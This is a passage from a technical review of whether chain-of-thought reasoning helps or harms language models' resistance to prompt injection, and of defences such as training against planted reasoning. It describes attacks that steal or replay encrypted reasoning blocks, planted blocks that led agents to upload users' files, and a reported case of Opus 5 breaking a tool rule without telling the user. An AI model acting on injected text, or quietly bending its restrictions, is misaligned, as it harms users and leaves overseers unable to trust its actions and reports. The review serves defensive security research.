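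These comparisons also need repeated runs. On the travel tasks, reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's rate by 4.6 percentage points, but a comparison based on one run per task would point in the wrong direction 14% of the time.

Clear rules still help newer agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that required running commands on a computer. Models with higher scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning were only slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.28, which could easily be chance with 19 models). Adding defensive rules to the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of cases where attacks often worked, though some models then did worse at their ordinary tasks. This was a much larger improvement than GPT-5.6-Terra got from higher reasoning effort, although the models and attacks were different. The study didn't vary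 how long the models reasoned, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on having time to think about the rules.

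## Does hiding the chain of thought protect it?

Hiding a model's chain of thought can keep readers from seeing the secrets and dangerous details in it, but it does little to stop an attacker from steering it. The forged reasoning Ye and colleagues tested worked on several OpenAI models whose chains outsiders can't read. Hiding has also sometimes failed. In tests that ran until early July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and inserted hostile text into a chain where the user couldn't see it.

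### Longer chains contain more bad strings

When Wu and colleagues judged only final answers, more reasoning made open-weight models safer or left them about the same. They then scored the same 12 models on their chains of thought, failing a model if its chain contained something it shouldn't, regardless of its final answer.

Robustness fell in all three tests. R1-Qwen-14B's score for resisting prompt injection dropped from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to under 20% with 16,000, and its score for keeping a secret fell by roughly 60%. Scores for resisting harmful requests fell by 20–40% across the models. The attacks were simple and didn't target the chain of thought, so an attacker who did target it might lower robustness further.

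Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a short probability argument. Call a token bad if it gives away a secret or breaks a rule. Once a bad token has appeared, writing more can't remove it, so the chance that a chain contains one never falls as the chain grows. Suppose also that each token has at least a probability p of being bad, whatever came before it. The chance that the first token is clean is then at most 1 − p, the chance that the first two are both clean is at most (1 − p)², and so on. For L tokens,

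P(at least one bad token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

The formula for repeated attack attempts has the same form, but it assumes that attempts are independent. This formula doesn't need that assumption, because p is the minimum chance of a bad token at each step, whatever text came before. If p is 0.0001, the chance of a bad token is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a minimum risk at every token. A model may mention a secret while going over the prompt and never return to it. Language models give almost every token some tiny probability, so a minimum above zero often exists, but it may be too small to matter. If the minimum is one in a billion, the formula only shows that the risk over 16,000 tokens is at least 0.0016%. The table compares a constant risk with one that ends early.

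| Length of chain | Risk of 0.0001 at every token | Risk of 0.001 for the first 100 tokens, then none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 16,000 tokens | 79.8% | 9.5% |

R1-Qwen-14B doesn't fit either column. Its failure rate of about 10% at 100 tokens implies an average risk of roughly 0.001 per token. After that, an average risk of only about 0.0001 per token is enough to bring the failure rate to about 80% at 16,000 tokens. The model may be most likely to repeat hostile text early on, when it restates the prompt, or some prompts may be much riskier than others. Either way, the risk continued well past the first 100 tokens, so the measured decline supports the researchers' conclusion better than the formula does.

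### A bad string isn't always a bad action

In one injection test, the model has to explain an American law against accounting fraud, but the text it receives also asks what books are mainly made of. The researchers look for the answer, "paper". A chain of thought that includes "paper" along with a decision to leave it out would apparently count as a failure, even if the final answer covers only the law.

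A model often has to mention an instruction to reject it, so a thorough self-check can produce the string that the researchers count against the model. This could explain how a model's answers became safer while its chain of thought scored worse.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the danger depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's output, so an instruction that the model considers and rejects may do no harm. A secret, however, does harm as soon as the wrong person sees it. In another test prompt, the model guards a bank and must admit anyone who gives the password "paradox". If the model writes in its chain that the password is "paradox" and that it mustn't tell the user, it has decided correctly, but anyone who can read the chain now has the password. Dangerous instructions in the chain are also useful to a reader, even if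 the model refuses to give them in its answer.

### Tools can act before the answer exists

Hiding the chain also doesn't prevent an attacker from triggering actions while the model is still reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can call tools partway through their reasoning, and Anthropic's current models can reason between tool calls. If an injection gets an agent to send an email at that stage, the email has already been sent even if the agent later recognises the trick and writes a harmless answer.

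When Wu and colleagues ran their tests, open-weight models couldn't call tools in this way, so the researchers prompted them to write tool calls in their chains. They tested 750 cases of hostile text meant to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack at 100 tokens and about 87% of them at 8,000. Part of that drop may simply reflect the 100-token limit, which leaves hardly any room to write a call. A model trained to use tools might also behave differently. But the danger doesn't depend on anyone reading the chain. The developer's software often carries out the call, so it can block a dangerous one without seeing the reasoning.

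### What encryption guarantees

Providers hide the chain of thought by encrypting it before sending it to the customer. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that a hosted service doesn't always store a conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue, so the provider includes that reasoning as an encrypted block, which it decrypts when the customer sends it back. OpenAI offers these blocks to customers who have turned storage off, according to its developer reference, as quoted in the developer forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*.

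The encryption keeps anyone without the key from reading a block and lets the service reject a block that someone has altered. A block that the service accepts must therefore have come from the provider. But unless the provider also records which customer, conversation and model the block came from, the service can't tell whether someone has reused it elsewhere.

In May 2026, Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in other conversations and in other accounts. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green moved the block to a new conversation in a second account, the number appeared there. He inferred that each provider was probably protecting everyone's reasoning with a single key. But when he told a model not to reveal something, it mostly complied, even after he moved the block. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce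 his results. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might add a warning for developers.

Encryption also leaves the length of the reasoning visible. Green gave a model a secret that it refused to disclose, then set it a task that required more reasoning when a digit of the secret was 1 than when it was 0. He could distinguish the two digits by the number of tokens and even by the response time. Stronger encryption wouldn't fix this, because the leak comes from how long the model reasons.

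### What the hidden blocks contained

Panfilov and colleagues turned Green's observation into a practical attack. They found that blocks worked across conversations, customers and, with some exceptions, different models from the same provider, and they used this to recover the text. They had no originals to compare it with, but on 120 programming problems per model, its length typically matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed, and 82–89% of chains came within 5% of their original length. This is good evidence that little was missing, but it doesn't prove that every word was recovered correctly.

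Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can study or repeat it. The researchers collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They then used a language model to search the text for private information. It found some in 0.3% of the blocks, but 4.9% of the records had at least one leak. The researchers counted 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Some of the personal details belonged to fictional people in test scenarios, but the records of real users contained 62 API keys, which give software access to a service, and 33 passwords.

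Of the 704 private items in genuine users' records, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of the user, and users may have deleted others from the visible text before publishing it. Requests to clean up a record were a recurring cause, because the model listed in its reasoning the secrets it had to remove. By checking the visible text this way, the model created another copy of the secrets, which the user couldn't see or edit.

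One result also supports Wu and colleagues' concern about harmful requests. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 a question about car theft that called only for advice to carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning contained details that could help a thief. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

### Hostile text that nobody could see

A block could also carry hostile text into a chain of thought. Panfilov and colleagues placed a block containing a malicious instruction in an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. The user wanted a script to add a slide to a presentation. The model wrote one that added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In another demonstration, they put a block into the record of a long research task. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the task, it uploaded a file of research notes after every change.

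The researchers don't give a success rate for either attack, and both require the victim to continue a conversation that came from someone else. But these blocks are harder to detect than forged reasoning on a web page, which a model may notice because it has the wrong label or doesn't sound like the model's own thoughts. The blocks contained a model's real reasoning, and the service presented it that way. The user and any outside monitor saw a clean conversation, and the encryption that stops attackers from editing a chain also kept the user from inspecting it.

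Refusing prefills doesn't prevent this either. An attacker who can't write directly in the chain of thought might get one model to produce the desired reasoning and then pass that reasoning to another model.

### Tying a block to its conversation

The most thorough fix that Panfilov and colleagues propose is for providers to keep all reasoning on their own servers and give customers only a reference number. This would need more storage and make the service more complicated. Otherwise, a provider could bind each block to its origin by attaching a tag. Leaving out some random values that make it harder to forge, the tag is

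tag = H(user, conversation, H(previous block))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone moves the block to a different account or conversation, the tag no longer matches and the service can reject it. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order, but could no longer reuse a single captured block on its own.

Customers also have good reasons to change a conversation. They cut old messages to save space, branch off to try an alternative, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. The strictest binding would break all of these. Tags can't protect blocks that are already public. The researchers recommend retiring the old keys for those blocks, although this also prevents the rightful owners from resuming their work.

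All the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues say the main change was a stricter check that a block belongs to its conversation and model. Anthropic has since gone further than its rule against editing the messages before a block. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September 2026, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The same applies to Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the service drops it and the model continues without it. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to protect private information in leaked transcripts and make distillation harder.

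Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning. For example, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.2. This keeps the strongest models' reasoning away from weaker ones. A weaker model's reasoning can still enter a stronger model's context, so a mistake or a planted idea could pass from the weaker model to the stronger one within one conversation.

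None of these checks removes a hostile influence that entered the chain through the model's own reasoning. If a model reads an injection on a web page and reasons about it, the resulting block is genuine and in the right place, so it passes. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove injected text or secrets from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after the point where they first appear. This advice is consistent with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can influence a model's answer through the chain even when the chain doesn't mention it.

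A more basic limit is that the model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so an attacker may still get the model to repeat it. In a public contest that Wu and colleagues describe, attackers got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. This rate is low, but an automated attacker can make many attempts.

### Who can still write in the chain?

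The table compares what customers can supply to hosted models with what anyone can supply to an open-weight one. The Claude 5.2 and 5.5 entries come from Anthropic's current documentation, and the GPT and Gemini entries come from Panfilov and colleagues' tests in July 2026.

| Models | Can a customer prefill the visible answer? | What reasoning can a customer supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | Unedited blocks, with the earlier conversation unchanged |
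| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No | Unedited blocks; the earlier conversation must also stay unchanged for accounts opened since 31 August 2026 |
| Claude 4.5 models | Yes, with reasoning switched off | Unedited blocks, which in July could come from other conversations |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 models (July 2026) | Apparently not | Unedited blocks, including ones from other conversations |
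| Gemini 3 models (July 2026) | Yes | Unedited blocks, including ones from other conversations |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Any text |

The providers tightened their checks on reasoning blocks after those tests, so customers can probably no longer move the blocks as freely on GPT and Gemini models. The fixes didn't concern prefilled answers, which Gemini may still accept. Some older Claude models accept them, including Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November.

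A prefilled answer is also less useful for attacking a self-check than prefilled reasoning. On the older Claude models, Anthropic allows a prefilled answer only when reasoning is off, so there is no chain of thought containing a check to corrupt.

### What outsiders lose

Customers see less of Claude's reasoning than they used to. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to Claude. According to its *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full chain of thought, while Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy. In *Extended thinking*, AWS told customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 to contact their account team. Anthropic's current documentation lists no setting that returns the raw chain. Anthropic's recent models return no readable reasoning by default, and customers who ask for it get a summary written by a different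 model.

The summary may misrepresent the chain of thought. On a competition geometry problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly derivation, but the text that Panfilov and colleagues recovered began by identifying the problem as a known one and stating the correct answer before trying to solve it. They found a considerable number of misleading summaries. Some of the GPT reasoning they recovered was also barely legible, which readers could not tell from a fluent summary.

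Hiding the full chain may not make an attack on the self-check much harder to spot. Models often leave out of the chain what influenced them, and the monitors in Gema and colleagues' experiment gained little from reading it. Hiding the chain matters more after something has gone wrong, because a developer whose agent has approved a dangerous action can't search it for a false rule or a misread source. Outside researchers also can't repeat the experiments with planted reasoning on the private chains of the newest models.

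Hiding the chain of thought also has a safety benefit. If everyone can read it, a developer has a reason to train the model not to write anything embarrassing or dangerous there. That training could make the chain a less reliable record of the model's reasoning, and so less useful to the developer's own monitors. As long as the chain stays hidden, the model can also reason through a harmful request before refusing it without showing users harmful text.

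Some providers offer to delete reasoning after each turn. Attackers then have no block to steal or poison, but nobody can examine the reasoning later, and the model may have to work things out again. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider lifting the encryption on older models' reasoning so that many more people could study it. Competitors would gain less from copying those models, but their reasoning would also reveal less about how the newest models check themselves.

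## What do tests of deployed models show with reasoning on and off?

Anthropic has tested several Claude models against prompt injection with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the attackers' success rate in half the comparisons and raised it in the other half. The results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model.

Anthropic calls reasoning "extended thinking", or just "thinking". In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July), an agent works on a task while reading material that contains hostile instructions. There are three settings:

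- **Coding:** 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan, which trained it against earlier Claude models.
- **Computer use:** 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The agent operates a graphical interface, and Shade is again the attacker.
- **Browser use:** 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7.

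Anthropic ran each test with and without external safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity and flag tool results that look like injections. In the July browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which also checks the agent's riskier actions before they run.

The table gives percentages. In each pair, the first figure is with thinking and the second is without. "Attempts" means the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" means the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its February card. A dash marks a missing figure.

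| Setting | Model | Card (2026) | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 4.6 | May | 12.71 / 45.26 | 90.0 / 100 | 2.99 / 8.70 | 80.0 / 100 |
| Coding | Opus 4.7 | May | 2.34 / 10.43 | 60.0 / 92.5 | 0.43 / 1.76 | 25.0 / 52.5 |
| Coding | Mythos Preview | May | 0 / 0.03 | 0 / 2.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
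| Coding | Opus 4.8 | May | 7.03 / 17.44 | 57.5 / 95.0 | 2.09 / 4.11 | 37.5 / 65.0 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | July | 0.31 / 0.29 | 17.5 / 15.0 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 12.5 / 12.5 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | July | 0.45 / – | 20.0 / – | 0.41 / – | 27.5 / – |
| Coding | Opus 5 | July | 0.56 / 0.41 | 32.5 / 20.0 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | February | 17.8 / – | 78.6 / – | – | 57.1 / – |
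| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | May | 12.0 / 14.4 | 42.9 / 64.3 | 6.21 / 6.32 | 64.3 / 78.6 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.7 | May | 0.46 / 0.39 | 7.1 / 21.4 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 14.3 / 35.7 |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | May | 0.43 / 0.39 | 21.4 / 14.3 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 21.4 / 14.3 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | May | 7.14 / 6.21 | 50.0 / 64.3 | 5.11 / 3.75 | 57.1 / 64.3 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | July | 2.25 / 6.04 | 28.6 / 50.0 | 1.46 / 3.82 | 28.6 / 50.0 |
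| Computer use | Mythos 5 | July | 0.82 / – | 28.6 / – | 0.46 / – | 21.4 / – |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | July | 0.54 / 0.39 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 0.25 / 0.43 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.6 | May | 50.7 / 47.3 | 76.0 / 76.7 | 23.6 / 12.5 | 46.5 / 30.2 |
| Browser | Opus 4.7 | May | 40.0 / 41.1 | 78.3 / 74.2 | 4.2 / 1.4 | 12.4 / 8.5 |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | May | 5.9 / 3.7 | 14.0 / 10.8 | 2.4 / 2.5 | 6.2 / 3.1 |
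| Browser | Opus 4.8 | May | 31.5 / 17.8 | 62.8 / 46.5 | 0.5 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5 / 17.8 | 62.8 / 46.5 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93 / 1.01 | 7.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | July | 29.7 / – | 55.0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| Browser | Opus 5 | July | 3.70 / 4.30 | 8.5 / 11.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on Opus 5's perfect browser score, which the model achieved only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, about 4% of attempted attacks succeeded.

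### Large effects in opposite directions

The table allows 18 comparisons between thinking on and off without safeguards, covering six models in three settings. Thinking lowered the per-attempt attack success rate in nine comparisons and raised it in the other nine. The rate fell in four of the six coding comparisons, three of the six browser comparisons and two of the six computer-use comparisons.

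Many of the differences are too small to matter. Mythos Preview's computer-use rates of 0.43% and 0.39% correspond to about 12 and 11 successes in 2,800 attempts. Opus 5 had about 15 and 11 successes, and in each mode all of them came from a single scenario.

Opus 4.8 is the most informative case because thinking made a large difference. In coding, thinking cut the attackers' success rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. Attackers succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios without thinking and in 23 with it, so at least 15 scenarios were vulnerable only when thinking was off. In the browser test, thinking raised the attackers' success rate from 17.8% to 31.5%, and at least 21 scenarios were vulnerable only when it was on. Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

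Whether thinking helps or hurts can also depend on how Anthropic counts success. In computer use, thinking slightly raised the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8, from 6.21% to 7.14%, but reduced the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded at least once from nine to seven of 14. Thinking seems to have made some scenarios safer and others easier to attack repeatedly. The two measures give opposite results in five of the 18 comparisons.

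### The choice of model and safeguards often matters more

Each comparison here starts from the table's results for Opus 4.8 with thinking on and safeguards off. In coding, turning thinking off multiplied the attack success rate by 2.5, while adding safeguards cut it by a factor of 3.4 and switching to Opus 5 cut it by a factor of about 12.6. In the browser test, turning thinking off cut the rate by a factor of 1.8, adding the safeguards tested in May cut it by a factor of 63, and switching to Opus 5 cut it by a factor of 8.5.

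Thinking can reduce attack success about as much as safeguards do. It cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 in coding 3.6-fold, from 45.26% to 12.71%, and adding safeguards cut it a further 4.3-fold. For Sonnet 5 in computer use, the rate fell from 6.04% to 2.25% with thinking and to 3.82% with safeguards alone.

Newer models aren't always more resistant. VentureBeat pointed out in May that the attack success rate in the browser test with thinking on had fallen with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But the browser rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5, and the rate in computer use rose from 0.46% for Opus 4.7 to 7.14% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 a better compromise than Opus 4.7 because it less often mistook harmless content for an attack.

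The safeguards also had uneven effects, and barely helped Opus 4.8 in computer use, where 5.11% of attempts still succeeded with thinking on. In some computer-use tests, the share of vulnerable scenarios rose when Anthropic added safeguards. With 14 scenarios, one lucky attempt out of 200 can raise this share by seven percentage points, as happened with Opus 4.8 with thinking on.

### Which mode did the attackers practise on?

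The tests use the same model and scenarios with thinking on and off, which makes them cleaner than comparisons between a reasoning model and a different chat model. But they use attacks developed earlier, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the attackers practised on models with thinking on or off. This could bias the result. Suppose thinking makes no difference overall, but each mode is vulnerable to a partly different set of attacks. If red-teamers search with thinking on and keep only the attacks that work, those attacks will succeed more often with thinking on than off.

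Shade learned its coding attacks against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, while people developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's opposite results in coding and browsing could therefore come from the attacks as much as from the settings. Thinking might also help an agent complete a complicated malicious task once it has accepted the instruction, which would raise the attack success rate even if the agent were no easier to fool.

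The absolute rates also depend on where the attacks came from. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in its February system card. The ready-made version of Shade couldn't break Anthropic's later coding agents either, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one. The stronger version succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.6, one of the models it had been trained on. A low rate for Opus 5 might be partly because the attacker hadn't been trained on it.

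Other features of the tests exaggerate the danger. Shade practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for testing, and it got 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated failures may get them noticed. Claude Cowork, the product used in July's browser test, always runs with probes, so the rates in the "no safeguards" columns don't apply to its users.

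### Gray Swan's benchmarks

The May card also gives results with and without thinking on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which has 19 scenarios. With 100 attempts, an attacker had a 9.6% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 14.4% without. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 15.9% and 20.7%. For Opus 4.7, the rate was higher with thinking (6.0%) than without (4.8%). *Claude Opus 4.6*, an article about that model's safety, also reports a higher rate with thinking on one benchmark (21.7%, compared with 14.8% without).

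Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models scored too well for the differences to mean much. Opus 4.5, an older model, had done much worse on an earlier Gray Swan test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers had a 4.7% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 63% chance with 100.

The replacement, Indirect Prompt Injection, uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models in a public competition. Every model used thinking, so the benchmark can compare models but can't show the effect of turning thinking off. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The chance was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and ranged from 20.0% for Sol to 43.9% for Luna among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic tested its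 own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference probably doesn't favor Claude.

A good score on this benchmark doesn't guarantee resistance elsewhere. Mythos 5 scored 2.6%, close to Opus 5's score, but nearly 30% of browser attacks succeeded against it without safeguards. Opus 5 did much worse in Edelman and colleagues' test, where attacks that imitated the user succeeded 30% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks came from a fixed collection, and Anthropic warns in the same card against relying on such collections.

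### Fewer chances to compare the two modes

This comparison is harder to make with the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026), Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn thinking off, so customers can't check what it contributes.

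Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any difference in their scores would come from the safeguards, so the two can't provide the missing comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in a single section, which tests known attacks on connectors that link the model to outside services, VentureBeat reports. The card doesn't compare modes. It generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation per answer, though OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk. For prompt injection, the results may carry over on average, since Yin and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made only a small difference to GPT-5.6-Terra.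 But Opus 4.8's results show that a model's mode can sometimes make a large difference.

The comparisons in the table therefore come from one company, and they stop at Opus 5. They can't be extended with confidence to GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, whose developers train them differently. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) makes the related complaint that Opus 5.5's launch page compares the model with its predecessor in ways outsiders can't check. Anthropic does publish unfavourable results, such as Mythos 5's browser rate, which is some reason to trust the rest.

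### The tests score actions, not reasoning

In the browser test, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks used forged reasoning or false rules, or whether the agent noticed the injection in its chain of thought and obeyed anyway. If attacks succeed less often with thinking on, the self-check may have caught more of them, or the agent may have spent longer on the user's task and never acted on the injection, without recognising it as an attack.

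Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Opus 5 found a case where the self-check failed without an attacker. The model had been told not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. When its normal browsing tool couldn't open a page, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the rule was unambiguous. It then argued that a literal reading would be absurd, adopted a narrower one, and fetched the page with a command-line tool. It didn't tell the user that it had broken the rule. Attempts like this to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The injection tests don't measure how much more often hostile text could lead a model to justify breaking a rule in this way.

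## What makes a self-check harder to steer?

Developers can train a model to question planted reasoning, help it recognise untrusted text, or limit what it can do after reading that text. Training has made small models much better at recovering from planted reasoning. Limits enforced outside the model protect an agent's actions more reliably, but the agent completes fewer tasks. A false rule can still get past most of these defences, because the model applies it while doing the task its user set.

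### Practice at recovering

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes a chain and an answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The model writes the whole chain itself, so it seldom has to recover from an opening that argues for the wrong verdict. Peng and colleagues, who had found that 200 planted words could change a model's safety verdict, designed RECAP to provide that practice:

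1. For each harmful request, a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model writes five chains, and a safety classifier helps to pick an unsafe one.
2. For each harmless request that sounds dangerous, a version of the same model that refuses too much writes a chain in favour of refusal.
3. The model in training gets about half of these requests with the first 500 words of the bad chain already in place, and the rest without them.
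4. It continues the chain and answers, 16 times per request. Other models score only the final answer.
5. The update changes the probability of the tokens that the model wrote itself and leaves out the planted words.

The size of the update depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same request. If attempt i earns the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

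Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a harmful request end in a refusal and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 follow the planted reasoning and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of about 1.7 and each harmful answer about −0.6. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to write the reasoning that led it to reject the planted reasoning and refuse.

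Peng and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. Three thousand of these were mathematics problems, which never had planted reasoning. The table shows the percentages of safe, helpful or correct answers for RECAP and for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

| Test | 8B model, ordinary → RECAP | 14B model, ordinary → RECAP |
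|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 96.8 → 99.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| The same requests with planted unsafe reasoning | 79.2 → 98.7 | 80.5 → 98.1 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 → 88.8 | 77.6 → 91.7 |
| Jailbreaks (Fortress) | 68.9 → 86.8 | 67.9 → 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 → 91.9 | 96.8 → 96.8 |
| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 82.8 → 91.8 | 95.0 → 97.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 82.2 → 83.6 | 88.8 → 90.0 |
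| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 66.7 → 70.0 | 86.7 → 86.7 |

The researchers report average relative gains of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness, or about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful requests comes from those with planted reasoning, because ordinary training had already taught both models to refuse plain ones. The jailbreak result is more surprising, since those prompts contained no planted reasoning. Mathematics scores held steady or rose slightly.

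The method works only if the planted openings are unsafe. When the researchers used safe openings, the model earned its reward by continuing them, and it ended up less safe than after ordinary training. Planting unsafe reasoning on every harmful request worked less well than planting it on half, because the model didn't learn to start reasoning safely on its own.

Peng and colleagues then tried attacks aimed at the method. In one, they replaced the whole chain with unsafe reasoning, so the model could write only the answer. The RECAP models still gave safe answers 98.1% (8B) and 96.5% (14B) of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. In another, they put the bad opening back after each recovery. After three rounds, RECAP's score was 97.4%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training.

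Attacks on the request itself worked better than attacks on the reasoning chain. When harmful requests were disguised as programming tasks, the 8B model gave safe answers 79–85% of the time, compared with 52–63% after ordinary training. The weakness to disguised requests matters in practice because anyone can reword a request, while writing directly in the chain requires a model or service that accepts prefills.

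### Training against a saboteur

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to correctness. In its method, GASP, one model plays two roles. The "polluter" damages a chain of reasoning, and the "agent" tries to reach the right answer anyway. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the polluter receives the opposite. As the agent improves, the polluter has to find more effective errors.

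The researchers used mathematics problems that the original model had solved in all four attempts. They cut a correct chain at the start, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and let the polluter rewrite roughly the next tenth of it. The agent continued from there.

At first the agent almost never recovered, so it had little to learn from. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. With a 1% chance of recovery per attempt, for example, only about 15% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success (1 − 0.99^16).

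To get past this, Li and colleagues showed the model the clean and damaged passages side by side and had it write a short repair. They then trained it to produce that repair when it could see only the damaged version. For Qwen3-8B, recovery on school arithmetic problems rose as follows, with GPT-5 supplying the errors at test time:

| Training | Problems solved despite the planted error |
|---|---|
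| None | 14.7% |
| Self-play without repairs | 44.4% |
| Self-play with repairs written by GPT-5 | 66.9% |
| Self-play with the model's own repairs | 98.7% |

The smaller model could learn less from GPT-5's repairs, even correct ones, because it was unlikely to write anything like them. Its accuracy on undamaged problems also rose, from 84.9% to 93.7%. The other three models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts.

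The starting figure of 14.7% is oddly low. Von Recum and colleagues found that most models recovered from a single wrong step nearly every time, so GASP's errors may have been unusually misleading, or its test unusually hard. The training also helped much less with the model's own mistakes. When Qwen3-8B rechecked its wrong answers, it corrected 10.7% of them, up from 4.2%. The planted errors, by contrast, were in problems it could already solve.

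*Seirênes* (2026) describes a similar game that uses misleading hints instead of damaged steps. A hint earns more reward the further it lowers the success rate, and ordinary training continues alongside so that the model stays good at clean questions.

### The price of suspicion

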